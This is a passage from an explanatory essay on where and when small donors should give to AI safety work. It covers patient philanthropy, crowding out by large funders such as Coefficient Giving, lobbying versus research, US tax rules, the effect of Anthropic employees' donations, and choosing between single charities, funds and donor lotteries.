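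Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now may well meet that condition. Donors probably don't, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by 2027, when people would be scarcer than money. Forethought recommends that funders of this kind of work concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. By then new organisations will have had time to grow, and funders may be able to hire AI systems as researchers in almost unlimited numbers. Forethought calls its analysis rough and says it could easily have reached a different ranking on another day.

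The advice also applies better to billionaires than to small donors. A $10,000 gift can pay for a project that is ready to start, even if the field can't absorb $10 billion. As the earlier model of a field with a deadline showed, an early deadline can make an extra dollar more valuable because less money will have been given before it.

### The case for investing first

A donor can also invest the money and give a larger sum later. Supporters call this patient philanthropy, and its best-known advocate is the economist Philip Trammell. He notes that some funders care more than others about getting results soon. If these impatient funders will pay for the early work anyway, a patient funder can do more good by saving money until they have spent theirs. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), Trammell finds that patient funders invest everything for long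 periods in a variety of circumstances. In the simplest cases in the 2024 version, patient funders spend nothing early on and less patient funders spend nothing later.

*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* applies a similar idea to global health and development. It assumes that an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich. If investments return r a year and poor people's incomes grow at g a year, the good a gift does after t years, relative to giving now, is:

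((1 + r) ÷ (1 + g))^t

With a 7% annual return and 2% annual growth, a gift does 61% more good if the donor waits ten years, and about 120 times as much if the donor waits a century.

In the comments on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a critic of waiting to donate used the same growth rates to reach the opposite conclusion. At 7% a year, $1 million becomes $868 million in a century. The million would save about 285 lives today at $3,500 each, while the larger sum would save only 96 if each life then cost $9 million, roughly the value that American estimates place on a life now. The result depends on that $9 million figure, but a rich country can be willing to pay far more to save a life than the cheapest available method costs. If that method cost less than about $3 million per life, waiting would save more lives.

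A defender of waiting replied with the example of a country that will stay poor for 200 years unless someone helps it grow. Spending now has a 1% chance of starting that growth, while spending in 100 years has a 4% chance because the fund will be much larger. Giving now brings an expected two extra years of prosperity (1% of 200), and waiting brings four (4% of 100). The defender argued only that donors should save some more money for later, not that malaria charities should stop buying nets.

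The other arguments against waiting are more practical. A foundation may not survive a century, and its future managers may have other priorities. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, points out that poor people who received the money today could invest it at 7% themselves. If they would rather spend it on food or a roof, a donor needs a good reason to overrule them. Returns are also uncertain over short periods. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq, an American share index dominated by technology companies, had fallen more than 11% since early October.

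### How fast to spend on AI safety

For AI safety, the main danger of waiting is that the money comes too late. Researchers have built models of how quickly funders should spend, with different results:

- *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* recommends investing everything while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within a decade, then spending about 3% of capital a year as the median date comes within a few decades. In the same analysis, the rate doesn't exceed 5% even with aggressive timelines.
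- Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, recommend spending at least 5% a year and in some cases up to 35%. They put actual spending at no more than 3% at the time.

Both models treat funders as one group that chooses its spending together. A small donor can't choose the total, so when they should give depends on whether the group is spending too much or too little. If the group should spend 10% a year but spends 3%, a small donor who cares about AI safety should give everything now.

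Neither model's output deserves much trust on its own. The first model's author says it is wrong, though perhaps right in the ways that matter. A commenter on the second model found it very counterintuitive that spending would peak after the most likely date for AGI, and wondered whether this counted against the model.

If money for AI safety becomes useless once AGI arrives, investing it at 7% for another year is better than giving now only if the chance that AGI arrives within that year is below about 6.5%. Assuming the chance is the same every year, the Metaculus median date of October 2032 implies about 11% a year, so a donor who accepts it should give now. The expert panel's median of 2050 implies about 3%, so a donor who accepts that date could wait. Money might still be useful after AGI arrives, for hiring AI researchers or for other good causes, which would make waiting less risky.

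Other people's giving is a further reason not to wait. In the basic model of diminishing returns, an additional dollar does about a third less good once the field's total spending has grown from $5 billion to $10 billion. A donor who invests at 7% would need a little over six years to make up for that. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion this year, so the field will probably reach $10 billion sooner than that.

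Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, argues that narrowly targeted work is often better done late, because it is hard to see far in advance which problems will matter. He considers choosing a field's direction, training its people and helping it grow more valuable early, because later work builds on them.

### Giving before Anthropic's donors do

In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman was considering using some of his savings to donate more than his usual 50%, because Anthropic's employees might soon give billions to the charities he supports (*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, 2025).

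He imagines having $200,000 for a charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. If he gives everything now, the charity has $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If he splits the money equally, it has $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The second $100,000 would add about 9% to this year's budget but only 1% to next year's. If each doubling of a year's budget buys the same amount of progress, that $100,000 does nearly nine times as much good this year as it would next year.

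That last assumption is questionable. If progress depends on everything the charity has spent since it began, the $100,000 adds the same amount to the total by the end of next year whenever he gives it, and giving early only brings some work forward. The better argument for giving early is that organisations need time to prepare for growth, as Kaufman has found running his biosecurity project. For example, according to KSL, GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, secured investment this year to build a supply chain for the phones recipients need, so that it can expand quickly if donations rise.

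One reader objected that large funders should already have moved money from years when a dollar does less good to years when it does more. If another funder brought forward $3 million of next year's $10 million in Kaufman's example, the charity would have $4 million this year and $7 million next year, and an extra $100,000 would do less than twice as much good this year as next year. KSL reports that in a public discussion in July, Coefficient's chief executive said it wants to "spend faster" in response to such trends, which suggests some of this is happening. But Coefficient says a staff shortage limits its grants, so it probably can't even out spending completely.

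The new money could also come slowly or go elsewhere. Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic might fail, or that its employees might be unable to sell their shares for a long time or might want to fund different work. Another reader warned that people who become rich often find reasons to keep money they had planned to give away. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can. That is a small share of the staff, though others may give without a public pledge. If the new donors ignore a charity, its budget won't jump, so this argument is no reason to hurry a gift to it.

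Limits on how fast charities can grow also weaken the case for early gifts. A charity with a budget of $1 million may struggle to use another $1 million well this year, even if funding is scarce. If it hires people in expectation of donations that never come, it may have to lay them off. An early gift is safer if it pays for something useful whether or not more donations follow, such as a manager the charity already needs.

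Anthropic listed sooner and at a higher value than Kaufman expected. He cited a possible valuation of $300 billion and a prediction market with a median listing date of June 2027. The company listed about seven months before that date, at a fully diluted value five times as high. On the day he wrote, Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported that one source thought the company might be ready to list in 2026, while another thought this unlikely.

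Most of the donations he expected still haven't arrived, because the lock-up restricts many employees' shares until spring. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the lock-up lasts up to 365 days for the co-founders, so much of their money may not reach charities before November 2027.

Donors who followed Kaufman's advice in 2025 therefore gave well before Anthropic's staff, though they also gave before Coefficient's own AI safety grants roughly tripled. In December 2026, the case for giving early is stronger for charities that Anthropic's donors are likely to support, because the money is now much more likely to come and those charities have only months to prepare for it.

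## Where within AI safety does a small donor's dollar add most?

A donor giving $1,000 to AI safety needs to find an organisation that will end up $1,000 better off. An organisation often gains less than that, because a large funder responds to the gift by giving less. GiveWell accounts for this crowding out when it estimates the impact of malaria medicine. The problem is probably bigger in AI safety, where Good Ventures supplied more than half of all charitable funding in early 2025, mostly through Coefficient Giving.

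### When a gift replaces someone else's money

Suppose a research charity has a $1,000 gap in its budget, and a large funder would have filled 80% of it anyway. If a small donor fills the whole gap, the charity ends up with only $200 more than it would have had, and the funder has $800 left for its next-best grant. The good the donor does is:

$200 × good per dollar at the charity + $800 × good per dollar of the funder's next-best grant

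The table assumes that the charity does 10 units of good per dollar.

| What the funder does with the $800 | Good done by the $1,000 gift |
|---|---|
| Makes a grant that does 8 units per dollar | 8,400 units |
| Makes a grant that does 3 units per dollar | 4,400 units |
| Leaves the money unspent | 2,000 units |
| Makes a grant that does harm, at −2 units per dollar | 400 units |

Another charity might do 6 units of good per dollar but have no chance of support from a large funder. A $1,000 gift there does 6,000 units of good, more than in any row except the first. The charity that does 10 units per dollar is better only if the funder's next grant would do more than 5 units per dollar.

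The third row is realistic, because Coefficient's shortage of grantmakers can leave money unspent for a year, according to *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The funder will probably spend the money eventually, so 2,000 units is a low estimate.

Small donors can rarely find out the true percentage, but they can ask a charity how its main funder sets its grants. A funder that tops up whatever others give will cut its own grant by most of a new gift, while one that matches donations will give more. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match up to $900,000 in 2025 gifts to Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers. Even then, the matching money might otherwise have gone to another good charity.

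### What large funders leave out

According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, the opportunities it recommends to outside funders are typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. One reason is that Good Ventures isn't well placed to support some organisations. Coefficient was trying to recruit large donors, so the figure may not apply to a gift of $1,000.

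Some of the gaps are legal. Private foundations such as Good Ventures can't give to election campaigns, and the law makes it hard for them to pay for lobbying. Other gaps come from worries about reputation or from different priorities. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, written by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours in early 2025, discusses types of work that Good Ventures doesn't fund, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, and groups linked to the rationalists, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Todd guessed that many of these organisations could reach only about 25% of the available money, and estimated that they had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round.

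When a large funder turns down a project because of a legal restriction, its decision is not evidence about the quality of the work. But a funder that rejects a project on its merits might be right, so a donor who funds that project needs some reason to think the funder was wrong.

Groups that attack AI companies also struggle to find large backers. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing her organisation money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient is wary of politically charged advocacy in general, which could also explain the refusal. Either way, a gift to PauseAI US is unlikely to displace one from Coefficient.

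Some charities that already have a large funder want other donors so that they depend on it less and can disagree with it. Many organisations get 80% of their money from one source, which Todd called extreme centralisation. Small gifts reduce this dependence only in large numbers. If a charity gets $4 million of its $5 million budget from one funder, a hundred new gifts of $1,000 lower that funder's share from 80% to about 78%.

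Very small projects are at a disadvantage with grantmakers because assessing them takes too much staff time for the money involved. If a grantmaker moves $30 million in 1,800 working hours, it moves nearly $17,000 an hour, so spending three hours on a $5,000 request would delay about $50,000 of other grants. A donor who already knows the applicant can decide in an evening, which also helps when a project needs the money within days.

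### The argument for lobbying instead of research

American tax law distinguishes charities, or 501(c)(3)s, from lobbying groups, or 501(c)(4)s. A charity can offer donors a tax deduction, but it can do only limited lobbying and must stay out of election campaigns. A lobbying group can lobby without limit, though gifts to it aren't deductible. It may also support candidates if that isn't its main activity, which people usually take to mean less than half its spending, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

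In 2026 some effective altruists began urging donors to stop giving to AI safety research and fund lobbying instead. They pointed out that in 2025 FAR.AI, a research group, raised more than $30 million, while Coefficient gave nearly $40 million to MATS and over $25 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers. Lobbying groups can't easily get money from foundations, most donor-advised funds or most employers' matching schemes, so they depend more on individuals. Supporters of the shift also argued that companies may ignore safety research unless the law makes them use it.

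To show the imbalance, they compared over $100 million of industry lobbying in 2025 with $310,000 by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which they called the largest AI safety lobbying group. This exaggerates the gap. The first figure covers all federal lobbying by eleven technology companies, including on taxes, competition and privacy. OpenAI spent $2.99 million, about ten times as much as the Action Fund. The second figure covers lobbying by only one group, which may not have been the largest. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another lobbying group, received a $3 million grant from Coefficient in 2024.

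The supporters also found only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient listed for 2025. A reader pointed out that they had missed several worth more than $1 million, including one to the Center for a New American Security. But those seem to have gone to charities too, so the claim that Coefficient funds little outright lobbying is probably right.

Some lobbying groups also needed money more than others. Eevee (2025), in *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, passed on a list showing that Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Future of Life Institute and Encode had already received large grants. The AI Policy Network, the Secure AI Project and the Action Fund were still looking for money. ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent extinction from AI, has accepted only gifts of $100,000 or more, so most small donors can't fund it.

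### What changed in 2026

Much more money has since gone into AI politics. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a lobbying group that wants stricter AI rules, and it later gave another $20 million. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that the group can't use the second gift to support or oppose any candidate. Transformer reports that Anthropic also barred the group from using the first gift to influence federal elections. The $40 million for education and policy work is about 130 times what the Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025.

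Other donors have funded election spending through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't coordinate with candidates. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports one such gift, from Dario Amodei, in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* to compare the Public First network with Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

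| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | more than $63 million | at least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress supported | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races undecided |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

The Public First total comes from the group itself. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* earlier reported that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That would leave only $40 million for elections, so the network probably raised more afterwards or included issue advertising in its total.

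These figures show that some political work on AI safety is no longer short of money. They don't show that safety advocates outspent the whole industry, because Meta alone planned to spend $65 million on state races. A $1,000 gift equals 0.3% of the Action Fund's 2025 lobbying spending, but only 0.0016% of what Public First spent on the midterms. Small lobbying groups may still be short of money even though the super PACs are not.

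Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, wrote in an October 2025 comment that some gifts to politicians and political committees seemed five times as impactful as gifts to the best lobbying groups. He gave no calculation there and invited only donors with at least $20,000 to contact him. His estimate predates most of the money in the table, and the next regular congressional elections are nearly two years away.

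Direct gifts to candidates may still be a good use of a small donor's money. The law caps what each person can give to a campaign, so a billionaire can't provide all the missing money alone. But only US citizens and permanent residents can give, and the gifts are public.

### What the lost tax deduction costs

For Americans who itemise their deductions, a gift to a lobbying group costs as much as a larger gift to a charity. Since 2026, they can deduct only the part of their charitable giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income:

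equivalent gift to a lobbying group = gift to charity − tax rate × (gift to charity − 0.5% of income)

A donor who earns $200,000, pays a 24% tax rate and gives $10,000 to charity would get no deduction for the first $1,000 and save $2,160 in federal tax on the other $9,000. The donor could instead give $7,840 to a lobbying group at the same cost. The lobbying group would have to do about 1.3 times as much good per dollar as the charity to be the better choice. For the richest donors, whose deduction saves them up to 35%, it would have to do about 1.5 times as much.

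The cost is lower for most small donors. If the same person gave only $1,000 in total, none of it would exceed the 0.5% floor, so they would lose no federal deduction by choosing a lobbying group. Americans who don't itemise can now deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts to charity, which saves someone with a 22% tax rate at most $220. State taxes and gifts of shares change these amounts.

Most donor-advised funds won't support lobbying groups, so donors have fewer options for money already in one. Michael Dickens keeps most of his charitable money in such a fund, so he chooses between advocacy charities for those gifts and considers lobbying groups separately.

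### Dickens's case for policy

Dickens thinks the distinction between research and advocacy matters more than tax status. MIRI, Palisade and PauseAI US are all charities that try to influence policymakers or the public. He says most advocacy charities are short of money too, because most large funders dislike this kind of work, though he isn't sure that will last.

His case for policy starts from a roughly 50% chance of extinction. He doesn't expect researchers to find a way to prevent it, and says nobody knows how to write safety regulations that would. He therefore wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. A ban would also leave more time for problems that alignment research doesn't solve, such as misuse of AI and AI's effects on animals. Policy work gets much less money than technical research, so he expects an extra dollar to do more in policy.

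He calls the ban a bad plan that is less bad than the alternatives, doesn't expect it to succeed, and admits that he has no strong argument for ranking it first. He has reviewed studies of protests and is fairly confident that peaceful ones help, but the good evidence is about nationwide protests, and PauseAI's are small. His preferred charity in 2025 was PauseAI US, partly because it organises letters to Congress.

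A donor can accept the point about neglect without sharing his pessimism. But the comparison also depends on whether policy work succeeds, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### The case against moving everything to advocacy

Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost his primary for Congress in June even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent against him. Leading the Future also lost a planned $25 million gift when Brockman backed out after protests from OpenAI employees, NDTV Profit reports. Heavy spending by big donors may have energised their opponents in some races, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. A small donor would have had trouble predicting these outcomes.

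Passing a law is also harder than blocking one. In the US, a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature, so a minority of senators can stop it. This makes money spent campaigning for new rules less likely to bring results, but it helps safety advocates when they are trying to block a proposal. In 2025, for example, PauseAI US campaigned against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and Congress dropped the ban.

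Voters may already agree with the advocates. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. This makes regulation more achievable, but reduces the value of persuading more people that AI is dangerous. People who can draft good rules may now be scarcer than public support.

Those people need research to draw on. A law that requires companies to test their systems for dangerous behaviour achieves little if nobody has a reliable test. Even a worldwide ban needs a way to check that countries are obeying it, which is one of the questions MIRI's governance researchers study. If, as Dickens says, nobody knows how to write effective regulations, that is a reason to fund research on them as well as to slow AI down.

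Lobbying is also hard for outsiders to judge, because much of it happens in private. A charity that publishes its experiments at least lets other researchers look for mistakes.

I think small donors in December 2026 have the strongest case for giving to small policy and advocacy groups that large funders avoid, provided they have checked the groups' work. The case is weaker for super PACs and for research charities that Coefficient would fund anyway.

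### Will Anthropic's money favour research the company likes?

Gifts from Anthropic's staff will affect which groups remain short of money. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a forum essay, asks what happens when an AI company's employees become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee that company. People who joined Anthropic because they believe in its approach will tend to support researchers who share that belief.

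Charities have different rules about such gifts. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. In March 2026, FAR.AI, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees.

Refusing direct gifts doesn't remove every financial tie. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Forbes has put the stake he donated to a nonprofit at up to 0.8% of the company, or as much as $12 billion at the listing valuation. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that this wealth helps fund METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. Protos has not verified the claim. Moskovitz says his foundation holds all the shares and that they bring him no personal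 benefit. The foundation would still have more to give away if Anthropic prospered, but that incentive doesn't show that METR's findings are biased.

Anthropic's political giving is some evidence against the simplest version of the worry. The company has funded a campaign for stricter rules, and Amodei wants governments to be able to block the release of dangerous AI systems, including Anthropic's own. Its staff may well donate generously to support regulation, but they have much less reason to fund groups that want to stop Anthropic from building more powerful models.

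A small donor who agrees with those groups therefore has good reason to support them now. A donor who prefers alignment research or model testing can expect richer donors to pay for much of it. METR, for example, announced $71 million of new commitments in six months, so another $1,000 would hardly change what it can do.

### One organisation, a fund or a lottery

A donor can choose an organisation, let a fund choose, or enter a donor lottery, whose winner directs the whole pool.

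| Option | What the donor has to judge | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | the quality of its work, its need for money and who else would pay | a mistake is easy to make and hard to notice |
| Expert-run fund | the managers' skill, honesty and priorities | the fund may avoid the same projects as large funders |
| Donor lottery | the rules at first, and everything else after winning | the donor will probably not choose where the money goes |

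Giving to one organisation makes most sense for a donor who knows something that large funders don't, perhaps from working with the people involved. For other donors, proper research can cost more than it is worth. If a donor's time is valued at $25 an hour, forty hours of research on a $1,000 gift costs as much as the gift.

A fund does that work once for many donors, but its managers have their own preferences. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, for example, favours projects whose benefits are easy to explain to many kinds of donors, which tends to exclude controversial advocacy. Donors can ask a fund what it would have done with another $100,000 last year. The answer is a better guide to what an additional donation would do than a list of the fund's most successful grants.

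In a lottery with 100 equal entrants, each has a 1% chance of having to spend the forty hours, which averages 24 minutes per entrant. Disliking the other entrants' views is no reason to stay out, since they could have given their own money to the same causes. But a charity usually has to hold the pool for the gifts to be deductible, so the winner can't give it to a political campaign and may not be able to give it to a lobbying group.

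Donors can also use an expert's judgement without giving the expert their money to allocate. Dickens looked for a grantmaker he could trust with the whole decision and didn't find one. Among the large grantmakers, he trusts the Survival and Flourishing Fund most, and it publishes a list of organisations that it thinks could use more than it gave them. A small donor using the list still has to check whether each organisation needs more money, because other donors can read the list too.
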